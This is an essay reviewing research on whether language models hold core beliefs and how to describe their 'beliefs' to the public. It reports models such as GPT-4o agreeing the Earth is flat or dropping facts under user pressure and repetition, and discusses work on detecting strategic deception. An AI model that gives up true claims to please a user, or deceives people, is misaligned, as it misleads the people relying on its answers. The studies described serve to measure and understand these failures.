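Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, asked whether models have any beliefs that they won't give up. They call a belief core when abandoning it would mean rethinking many other beliefs and which sources to trust. For example, navigation, time zones and astronomy all depend on the shape of the Earth. The belief that a friend still lives in Germany isn't core, because most people would drop it as soon as they heard that the friend had moved. You may be as certain of what you had for breakfast as you are of the Earth's shape, but that belief isn't core either, because little else depends on it.

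Thinkers in several traditions expect people to protect their core beliefs. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that certainties such as "I have hands" are not normally open to doubt, because all inquiry takes some of them for granted. Psychologists have found that people often invent excuses rather than abandon a belief central to their identity.

Sokol and colleagues chose five false statements, each of which contradicts a candidate for a core belief: the Earth is flat, the Apollo Moon landing was fake, Barcelona is the capital of Spain, evolution is false, and 2 + 2 = 5. After a model rejected a statement, the user pressured it with general doubts about whether a model can know anything, appeals to friendship and trust, criticism of how it argued, and attempts to build on its earlier concessions. The user offered no evidence about the claim itself, such as an observation that might suggest a flat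 Earth.

The first round, in autumn 2025, covered eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In February 2026 the researchers tested eight successors, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Developers have since released stronger models.

A model counted as giving way if it endorsed the false statement or openly suspended judgement about the true one. Becoming less confident or discussing the false statement as a hypothesis didn't count. Each model had five fresh conversations about each statement, and it only had to give way in one of them.

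By this standard, every model gave way. In the first round, this usually took three to eight turns. The models resisted least on Barcelona and most on 2 + 2 = 5. At first, they resisted the flat Earth more than Barcelona or the Moon landing. Sokol and colleagues attributed this to the amount of flat-Earth writing in the training text and to later safety training. GPT-4o eventually agreed that the Earth was flat and explained how the horizon and the Sun would work. A version of DeepSeek Reasoner agreed after an appeal to trust.

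The newer models were harder to talk out of a fact. Appeals to friendship and trust had been enough to make all eight older models give it up, but some of the newer ones rejected the premise of such appeals or let the conversation stall rather than give up the fact. General doubts about knowledge were more effective. A model would concede that its confidence only reflected its training data, apply that concession to ordinary facts, and then withdraw the fact in question. The most resistant models kept to the fact until the user started criticising how they argued.

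These doubts are a poor reason to believe in a flat Earth. If a model can't trust anything it has learned, it has no more reason to say "flat" than "round", and should suspend judgement, believing neither claim. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way whether it suspended judgement or endorsed a flat Earth. They don't report how often each occurred, so we can't tell from the total how many models ended up asserting that the Earth is flat.

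### What the revised version no longer claims

The first version of the paper concluded that all current models lack a key component of human-level cognition. The revised version of October 2026 concludes only that models did not protect the five facts under every kind of pressure in the test. It makes no claim about how often they failed.

Failing a model for giving way even once in five conversations is a demanding standard. If a model had a 1% chance of giving way at each turn, independently of the others, the probability that it would give way at least once in five 20-turn conversations would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Turns in a real conversation aren't independent, but the example shows that a model could hold firm on nearly every turn and still fail.

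The revised version also describes the procedure in two incompatible ways. In one, the user goes through all 20 turns whatever the model answers, and in the other, the conversation stops as soon as the model gives in. Only the longer procedure could show whether a model goes back to "round" a few turns after saying "flat".

Sokol and colleagues didn't test people in the same way, and they now say that their results don't establish a difference between people and models. They still find it suggestive that, when the models gave way, none of them kept the fact while admitting that they couldn't answer the argument, as a stubborn person might. But this is true by definition, since a model that kept the fact wouldn't have given way. In some messages, the user complains that the model is admitting the philosophical point while holding on to the fact, so models apparently did what a stubborn person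 would do, at least until the user pressed them further.

Lacking core beliefs is also different from having no beliefs at all. People who easily change their minds about where a friend lives still had a belief about it before.

### A changed belief, a supposition or deference

A model that switches from calling the Earth round to calling it flat may have changed its belief. It may have accepted the claim for the sake of argument, to see what follows. Or it may be agreeing with the user to avoid conflict, without believing that the Earth is flat.

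Sokol and colleagues tried to exclude suppositions by discouraging hypothetical agreement in their messages and not counting replies that a model presented as hypothetical. They accept that a model could have been pretending without saying so. Some of their messages also told the model to drop its caveats, which would remove the words that mark a supposition. GPT-4o's account of the horizon doesn't show whether it was only supposing, because someone exploring a supposition would also work out its consequences.

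Better evidence could come from copying the conversation just after the model says "flat" and continuing each copy differently. In one copy, the model plans a flight from Santiago to Sydney for a stranger who needs to save fuel. In another, a second user joins and insists that the Earth is round.

| What "flat" was | Flight for a stranger | Second user insists on "round" |
|---|---|---|
| A changed belief | Uses a flat map | Defends "flat" |
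| A supposition | Uses a globe | Explains that "flat" was an assumption |
| Deference | Uses a globe | Agrees with the second user |

The predictions aren't conclusive. A model whose beliefs change easily would also agree with the second user, and a very deferential one might use a flat map in case the first user was still watching. Sokol and colleagues suggest also checking whether the model's internal representation of the claim changes when the model gives in. That would help, but in the experiments on implanted facts, a probe could classify a claim as true even when the model soon abandoned it.

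A simpler check is to ask a model two questions. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) has models rate how likely an answer is to be true and, separately, how well they could defend it if challenged. An answer can be probably true but hard to defend. If, after a long sceptical argument, a model still rated "the Earth is round" as almost certainly true but no longer rated itself able to defend the claim, it would have lost the argument without changing its belief. But these ratings are also statements by the model, so deference could distort them too.

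### Repetition and contradiction

Someone who only repeats a claim provides no new evidence for it, so repetition is a good way to test for deference. Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona gave seven models 100 false statements, such as "A square has five sides", and repeated each one up to 50 times in the same conversation. According to ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet affirmed the falsehood least often, in 0.08% of turns, and GPT-3.5 most often, in 12.3%. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the statements at first, but by the fiftieth repetition it affirmed 18.

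The researchers also tried increasingly forceful arguments. DeepSeek-R1 then affirmed falsehoods in 22.2% of turns, the most of any model, but many of its replies were sarcastic, and the people who classified them often disagreed. Kelley reports in *Study*, the university's own account of the work, that all seven models were more easily misled on obscure topics. They are therefore probably harder to mislead about the shape of the Earth, which is very well known.

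Four of the models corrected all their earlier false answers when shown them again in a new conversation. The number of false answers was small and varied between models. Still, conversations don't change a model's weights, so any change of belief would have been confined to the conversation in which it happened.

An article in Stuff (2026) describes a test in which a model generates true and false statements about a film or book, checks them in a separate conversation, and then talks to a user who repeats the false ones. Models sometimes accepted statements they had already identified as false. In the Rochester Institute of Technology's article *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, a researcher compares this behaviour to people accepting misinformation under social pressure, and says the models recognise internally that a claim is false. The test supports the weaker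 conclusion that a model can identify the statement as false when no user is pressing it, and so is probably deferring to the user when it agrees. It doesn't show how the model represents the statement at the moment it agrees.

### Do models defend confident answers more firmly?

A model's reversals would look more reasonable if it deferred only when it was unsure. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* calls a model belief-consistent if, on average, it gives way no more often on answers it is confident in than on answers it is unsure of. A model that rarely gives way and one that often does can both meet this standard.

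Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested seven models on questions about code, science, mathematics and general facts. They measured each model's confidence in its answer, told it that the answer was wrong, and recorded whether it changed the answer. They then scored each model from −1 to 1, where 1 means that higher confidence always went with a higher rate of keeping the answer. Most scores were moderately positive. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini scored highest, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash scored no higher than much smaller open models.

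In another of their experiments, models stated whether a future event would happen and then bet on it at the odds from a prediction market. The models bet on the side favoured by their own confidence at most 79% of the time, and several did so less than half the time. Nearly all of them had chosen the right side in a practice bet on a fair coin, so they understood the task. If a model bets against what it has just said, its statement is weak evidence of a belief, even when nobody is pressuring the model.

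Based on Smolin and Wilder's results, later models seem to act more consistently. But Smolin and Wilder gave their models the evidence for each case in the prompt, while Pal and colleagues' models had to rely on what they had learned in training.

Reasoning before answering also helps a little. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) challenged nine reasoning models after they had answered correctly. Eight were significantly more consistent than ordinary post-trained models, by a modest 0.12 to 0.40 standard deviations. Half of the failures came from self-doubt or going along with the user. Self-doubt is more like losing confidence than being polite, so deference probably doesn't explain every reversal.

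### Changes without a user to please

Reading can also change a model's answers, even when no user argues for a position. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* asked models the same questions before and after they read up to 80,000 words of political writing. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated positions on political issues, and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. Stated views tended to move towards the politics of the text.

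The researchers then removed the sentences most relevant to each question. This didn't consistently reduce the changes, so the models probably weren't responding to particular facts or arguments. The general slant of the material may have been enough to cause them, as we would expect from a system that learned to continue text in a way that fits what came before.

When another model argued with GPT-5 instead, GPT-5's answers changed far more, by up to 72.7% with the most effective kind of persuasion, and its choices of action changed by about 40%. In longer conversations, its stated views changed early and then levelled off, while its actions kept changing. The changes in action suggest more than polite agreement. But the questions were about morals, politics and safety, on which a reasonable person might change their mind after a good discussion, so the results are little evidence of how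 firmly models keep to plain facts such as the shape of the Earth.

In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked sixteen fairly small open models whether simple, true statements about cities, medicines and word meanings were true, false or neither. They asked again after showing the models 100 statements about things that don't exist. These were either well-known fictions, such as the city of Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean, or places and things the researchers had made up, such as the city of Norminsk in Jamoates.

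The models changed more of their answers after reading made-up statements than after reading well-known fictions. After the made-up statements, they no longer accepted 36.3% of all the true statements about cities. They had accepted only about 61% of those statements at first, so they reversed roughly 59% of their acceptances. After well-known fictions, they reversed about 43%.

Nobody had argued that Surat wasn't in India, so the models had no reason to change their answers. But the experiment didn't include a comparison with 100 ordinary sentences, so some of the effect may come from putting any long list before the question. In another version, the researchers retrained a probe to count made-up statements as true, without changing the model, and up to 32.7% of true statements lost their "true" label. This result shows that a probe's labels depend on its training, but it can't show that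 a model changed its beliefs.

### Beliefs with support

Some facts survive pressure better than others. *Illusions of Confidence?* tested whether models hold on more firmly to facts when they also know related ones. For each fact, the researchers wrote about eight related questions and calculated a score:

score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are how often it answers each of the m related questions correctly. If a model always answers the main question correctly but gets two related questions right 90% and 40% of the time, its score is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

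The researchers used only questions that a model had answered correctly every time, then exposed the model to other speakers who favoured a wrong answer or discussed a misleading one. For a Qwen3 model that reasons before answering, accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points on the facts with the highest scores and by 22.6 points on those with the lowest. Three other models showed smaller differences in the same direction. Since models have learned a great deal about eclipses, time zones and orbits, "the Earth is round" should, on this approach, be among their most secure answers. It held up better than most in Sokol and colleagues' first round, but not against every argument.

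*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, from September 2026, measures support differently, by adapting Leitgeb's stability theory. Suppose a model gives equally high probabilities to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. The belief about Oslo is then more fragile, because the model hasn't ruled out a rival. The measure takes every other proposition x that the model doesn't disbelieve and calculates the share of them that leave the belief P standing:

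γ(P) = (number of x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of x)

Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given x, which the researchers estimated by running a probe on sentences of the form "Given x, P". The threshold t is the lowest probability among the statements the probe counts as beliefs. If the probability of P stays above t given 180 of 200 other propositions, γ is 0.9.

In the 12 models tested, beliefs about cities were the most stable, with a typical average of 0.88, compared with 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for word meanings. The probability of a belief accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability. Less stable beliefs usually changed more when a user challenged them, though the evidence is uneven. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, and included zero in 24. The researchers caution against treating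 stability as good in itself, because a false belief that resisted all evidence would be perfectly stable.

### Why a reversal is not a pair of beliefs

A model that says the Earth is round in its first reply and flat in its eighth may have changed its mind without ever holding both beliefs at once, just as a child can believe in Father Christmas at five and not at ten. If the model was only deferring to the user, it may have believed throughout that the Earth is round.

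A model that can be persuaded to answer "flat" doesn't necessarily believe beforehand that the Earth is flat, even though its stored numbers stay the same throughout and it would still answer "round" in a new conversation. Similarly, a person who would become a flat-Earther after a year in a sect doesn't believe today that the Earth is flat. This is why the criteria for simultaneous inconsistency rule out any new information between the two answers, and a long argument is new information even if it is a bad one.

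Some of the models in the Arizona study switched back and forth. A model with a constant 30% chance of agreeing each time the user repeated a claim would do the same, without any change in its view. So the switching isn't evidence of two beliefs either, and looks more like having no settled view.

Sokol and colleagues' results count slightly against the idea that a model believes both claims in a single conversation. Their method led each model to agree to something it couldn't consistently hold alongside the fact, and the models responded by withdrawing the fact. A system that tolerated contradictory beliefs could have kept both. The models may only have been keeping the text of the conversation consistent, but in that case their final answer wasn't evidence that they believed the Earth is flat.

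Researchers could test whether a model holds both beliefs at once by giving it different tasks in separate copies of the same conversation. If it told the user that the Earth is flat in one copy and planned flights on a globe in another, it might only be deferring to the user in the first. To show that it held both beliefs, researchers would also need to find it relying on a flat Earth in tasks where the user's opinion made no difference.

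## How to describe such systems in public

Most people who read that a model "believes" something never see the conversations or probe readings behind the claim, so their picture of the model depends on the writer's wording. Researchers, journalists and companies all describe models with words like "believes", but they don't always mean the same thing by them.

### Do scientists mean it literally?

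Keeling and Street argue that when scientists write that a model is 75% confident of something, they generally mean it literally, as a description of the model's state of mind. The sentences look like statements of fact, and scientists support them with measurements, which would be odd if they thought there was nothing to measure.

Someone could resist this by treating "confidence" as shorthand for next-token probabilities. Keeling and Street reply that the shorthand would only cover claims about which word comes next, whereas scientists also attribute confidence in claims about who directed a film. But "75% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*" could be short for "gives 'True' a probability of 75% when someone asks whether Fincher directed it".

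Scientists might instead want only useful numbers, whether or not they reflect anything in the model. A user deciding how far to trust an answer only needs answers marked 80% to be right 80% of the time. But many of the scientists say they want honest models, which report their own confidence accurately. Keeling and Street quote one team's warning that a model could get good numbers "by simply imitating a calibrated individual". The warning only makes sense if the model's real confidence could differ from the numbers it gives. This is the better of the two replies, and it also counts against the shorthand about "True".

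The evidence comes from a few quoted papers, not a survey, and Keeling and Street accept that some scientists speak loosely. Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni give a less flattering account in a paper whose abstract appears in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026). They argue that many AI terms, such as "hallucination" and "agent", have a narrow technical meaning and a broader human one at the same time.

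"Belief" fits that description well. In decision theory, a "belief distribution" is the usual name for the probabilities that researchers obtain from a decision-maker. Jessica has never seen anyone object to the word when the decision-maker is an idealised rational agent. In the satirical seminar she published on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog in January 2026, the speaker uses "beliefs" in this technical sense, but the audience understands it in the human sense.

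The speaker keeps offering replacements. The audience rejects "risk representations" because models don't feel risk and "representation" might imply intent. By the end, the speaker is left with a "static mapping from tokens to tokens", someone objects that a mapping assumes a function, and nobody has heard a result. The audience is a caricature, but the problem is real. Many of the substitutes invite the same objection as "beliefs", and those vague enough to avoid it no longer describe what was studied.

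Readers of the post disagreed about how much this matters. One compared it to biologists saying that a body part was "designed" for a purpose, which everyone in the field understands. Another replied that such words had caused a lot of trouble when scientists tried to explain evolution to sceptics. Both may be right, since the first was thinking of specialists and the second of the public. A third suggested saying once, at the start, that the terms come from methods for studying people and don't carry their usual sense.

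### The case for keeping belief words

Belief words are useful because they let us predict what a system will do. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) adopt a form of interpretationism for this reason in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. In their everyday example, a programmer notices that Google's Gemini is giving bad advice because it "thinks" the project uses one software tool when it uses another. The programmer can then name the right tool in the prompt and try again. An explanation in terms of activations would be far longer, if anyone could give one, and wouldn't help the programmer find this fix any faster.

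Some important concepts also depend on belief. Lying means stating something you believe is false. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve something.

Suppose three chatbots each tell a user that the Earth is flat. The first learned this from bad training data and is mistaken. The second relies on a round Earth in everything else it does and is trying to mislead the user. The third is reading out lines for a play. Their replies could be identical, so readers couldn't distinguish the three cases from a description of only what the chatbots said. Developers who worry that an advanced system might hide its aims from them need to distinguish these cases.

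Belief words are just as useful for denying that a system is deceptive. A stick insect fools its predators without believing anything. Smith and colleagues suspect that some apparent deception by AI is more like this than like a poker player's bluff. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice has probably learned a reflex and isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

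Researchers could drop the mental vocabulary and simply detect false statements. Smith and colleagues think this might be more productive, but it wouldn't distinguish deception from error, because an honest model with outdated information also makes false statements.

Their own experiments are a reason for caution, though. When they told Gemini in its instructions that it was Alibaba's Qwen, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think the instructions had changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, it wasn't lying, and a researcher who called every contradiction between contexts a lie would get this case wrong. When they gave Gemini a more obviously fictional role, such as a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House, telling it to stop role-playing almost always brought back its real identity. Smith and colleagues conclude that models' beliefs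 depend on context far more than those of people or animals.

### The case against

Saying that a chatbot "believes" something can mislead readers, because the word suggests a settled view and a speaker who can answer for it. When a newspaper reports that a minister believes something, readers assume that the minister held the view yesterday, would repeat it to another reporter and can be challenged about it tomorrow. It isn't safe to assume this of a chatbot, which may answer the next user differently and may have no memory of the first conversation when someone complains.

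Wording matters most when something goes wrong. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* warns that human-like wording can dilute accountability by presenting an output as the system's own "judgement". If an airline's chatbot gives a customer a false travel time, saying "the chatbot believed the route was shorter" attributes the mistake to the chatbot, even though the airline chose the model, wrote its instructions and made it available to customers. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) notes that some companies have already argued that they aren't legally responsible for what their AI systems tell people.

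Describing models in human terms can also lead researchers to try the wrong remedy. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) give the example of "sycophancy", a model's tendency to agree with its user. Researchers who think of it as a character flaw may try prompts about independence and self-assertion. Similarly, someone who hears that a model believes in a flat Earth may try to argue it out of the belief, when the cause is a line of flat-Earth text earlier in the prompt.

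Ibrahim and Cheng credit comparisons with people for some advances, including prompts that get models to reason step by step, and they don't want to abolish such language. Shanahan (2023), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, likewise asks for caution with "believes" rather than a ban.

### How often writers use human-like wording

Ibrahim and Cheng measured how common this wording is in research by adapting a score called AnthroScore. Software hides the name of the system in a sentence and asks a small language model which pronoun would fit the gap:

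score = log [(P(he) + P(she)) / P(it)]

A sentence scores above zero if a person would fit in it better than a thing. An abstract counted as human-like if at least one of its sentences scored above zero. Across 158,847 computer science abstracts, the human-like share rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers about large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%.

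The score measures human-like wording of every kind, so it doesn't show how many of these researchers wrote that a model believes something. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, a study of newspapers, measures mental language separately. It reports that 45.5% of articles about language models presented the technology as an agent, something that acts, while only 8.8% used explicitly mental language. Journalists seem much more willing to write that ChatGPT does things than that it thinks.

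### Do the words change what readers think?

Critics of human-like wording usually assume that it changes how people see AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this on 815 people in the United States. Of these, 718 answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems. Half of the articles used human-like wording, and the other half had the same content with that wording edited out. For example, the claim that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do" became the claim that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

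The questions covered who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues compared how well the data fitted two hypotheses, that wording had an effect and that it had none. When they combined both kinds of technology, the data favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, the data favoured no effect on seven measures and weakly favoured an effect on one, the competence of AI teachers.

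The other 97 participants answered the same questions but read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, they had a clearly worse view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. So a single reading session can change people's opinions, but the wording alone had little effect. Hou and colleagues point out that small effects could still build up over years of reading.

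Inie and Druga (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people descriptions of invented AI products, some in human-like terms and some not. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in human-like terms, and their trust depended more on the kind of product than on how it was described.

The evidence on blame is less clear. Petersen and Almor gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. gave advice based on "what it knew" about users and "made an error". In the other, the advice came from "the company's data" and the dangerous recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I. Students with little experience of AI blamed the chatbot more in the first version, but experienced students did not.

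The statistical analysis also suggested that the first version shifted blame away from the company, but the plain averages hardly differed. On a scale up to 100, students rated the chatbot's responsibility at 50 in the first version and 49 in the second. They rated the company's at 72 and 69, which is the opposite of the predicted direction. Because the sample was small and the effect only appears once experience is taken into account, it would be unwise to rely on the result. An older experiment in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* found a more straightforward effect, but it changed much more than a verb. People held an AI system more responsible when the story presented it as an artist than when it presented it as an artist's tool.

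What people already think about a model's mind is correlated with how they use it. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) had 410 American adults rate ChatGPT on 20 mental capacities. The participants also took a quiz on which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they were shown a choice and told it was ChatGPT's, though it actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier. They could then change their own answer.

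Participants who rated ChatGPT highly on capacities such as knowing, reasoning and planning followed the advice much more often. Those who thought it had feelings followed the advice slightly less. The advice was right only about 62% of the time, no better than the participants' own first answers, so following it didn't help them. Believing wasn't one of the 20 capacities, but it seems closer to knowing than to feeling. If "believes" misleads readers, it may do so more by making a model seem well informed than by making it seem conscious. But the study measured people's existing opinions and didn't test whether a writer's wording creates them.

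None of these experiments tested how readers interpret "the model believes the Earth is round." Readers may infer that the model would give the same answer tomorrow, but that is still a guess, and it would be easy to test.

### Newsroom rules

The Associated Press, whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow, added a chapter on AI in August 2023. Its *AI* guidance tells journalists to avoid "language that attributes human characteristics to these systems", because the systems have no thoughts or feelings but can seem to. It also tells them not to call a chatbot "he" or "she". Meir's *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook* adds that reporters should show how a system works and who profits from it, and should check a company's claims about the power of its product before quoting them.

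This simple rule suits people who write to a deadline and would keep "believes" out of most headlines, but it treats the open question of whether models have thoughts as settled. It is also hard to follow. The stylebook's own entry on ChatGPT refers to how the chatbot "settles on its responses" and "reaches conclusions". Garance Burke, the journalist who led the work on the guidance, told the Reuters Institute that reporters should ask what "the model knows" if its training text includes conspiracy theories. That is a sensible question, and it would be clumsier without "knows".

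The Associated Press lets journalists use "hallucination", the common word for a model's false or invented statements, if they explain that it refers to a problem with the technology. Fortune (2023) quoted the agency as expecting to revise the chapter, and a later edition adds an entry on "AI agent". According to Talking Biz News, the agency also tells writers there to explain what the system does. The same approach would work for "believes", which writers could use if they explain what it means for a language model.

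Tech Policy Press' *We need to talk about how we talk about AI* calls for deliberate rephrasing in science, journalism and everyday speech. It concedes that the new phrasing may feel awkward at first, but argues that people pick up language habits from each other and would get used to it.

### Choosing a wording

The main options differ in what they tell readers and in what they might lead readers to assume.

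| Wording | What it gets right | What readers may wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| "The model believes the Earth is round" | It predicts the model's answers, corrections and flight plans | The model would defend this view in any conversation |
| "The model believes the Earth is round, in the sense that it answers and plans accordingly" | It makes the same predictions and tells readers how to check them | The model's belief is like a person's in other ways too |
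| "The model says the Earth is round" | It reports what anyone can see in the conversation | The model is sincere and would say so again |
| "The model gives 'round' a probability of 98%" | It reports a number that the model computed | The model is 98% sure about the Earth |
| "The model is playing a flat-Earther" | It explains why the model writes things that it rejects elsewhere | The model has a view of its own behind the part |

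Stating what "believes" means is the best choice where there is room for it, as in a research paper or a long article. But a journalist who quotes the sentence may cut the definition, and readers then see a scientist quoted as saying that the model "believes" something, with no explanation of the word.

"Says" hints at sincerity, though it seems neutral, because people mostly say what they believe. The present tense also suggests a habit. "Answered" is better for a single reply because it reminds readers that there was a question, which may have shaped the reply.

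A probability means little without the text that came before it. The statement "The model gives 'round' a probability of 98% after the words 'The shape of the Earth is'" is accurate, but few general readers would know how to interpret it.

Ibrahim and Cheng recommend role-play wording because it captures what is unusual about language models. It works well when a user has asked for a character, but badly for ordinary answers, because a reader who learns that a chatbot was "playing someone who thinks the Earth is round" can't tell whether to rely on it. The role-play accounts also disagree about whether there is anyone playing the part.

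### Four sentences rewritten

"The model believes the Earth is both round and flat" attributes belief in a single contradictory claim, which next-token probabilities can't establish. If those probabilities are the only evidence, a better sentence is "The model can continue a text with 'the Earth is round' or 'the Earth is flat', depending on what comes before." A writer who has also asked the model directly should add the result, for example "When asked, it answers that the Earth is round." Otherwise, readers may think the model favors neither claim.

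**"The model thinks there is a 0.5% chance that the Earth is flat."** Someone might write this about the imaginary model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.004 and "no" a probability of 0.796 when asked whether the Earth is flat. They could instead write, "When someone asks whether the Earth is flat, the model is about 200 times as likely to answer 'no' as 'yes'." This keeps the information and makes clear that the number describes the model's answers, not its opinion of how likely it is that the Earth is flat.

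In September 2026, ScholarPeer covered the University of Arizona study of repeated false claims under the headline "Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds". "Older Chatbots Sometimes Agreed With Falsehoods That Users Kept Repeating" would be more accurate. The researchers recorded replies, and the models may have been deferring to the user rather than changing their minds. Soomi Lee, who wrote the article, is more careful in its first sentence, which refers to changing "an AI model's answer". "Older" belongs in the headline because the seven models included GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since replaced. "Sometimes" belongs there because even the model that gave way most often did so on a small minority of turns when the user only repeated the claim.

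A reporter who has only the conversation to go on should write "The chatbot told a customer that the Earth is flat", not "The chatbot lied to a customer about the shape of the Earth". Lying requires the chatbot to have believed otherwise, and a false statement alone doesn't show that. If the chatbot also planned the customer's flight on a globe, the reporter could add "although it used a globe to plan her flight", which would give readers a reason to suspect that it was relying on a round Earth all along. To write "lied", the reporter would need evidence that the chatbot was still relying on a round Earth when it said "flat", and to write "deceived", evidence that it was trying to make the customer believe the Earth is flat.
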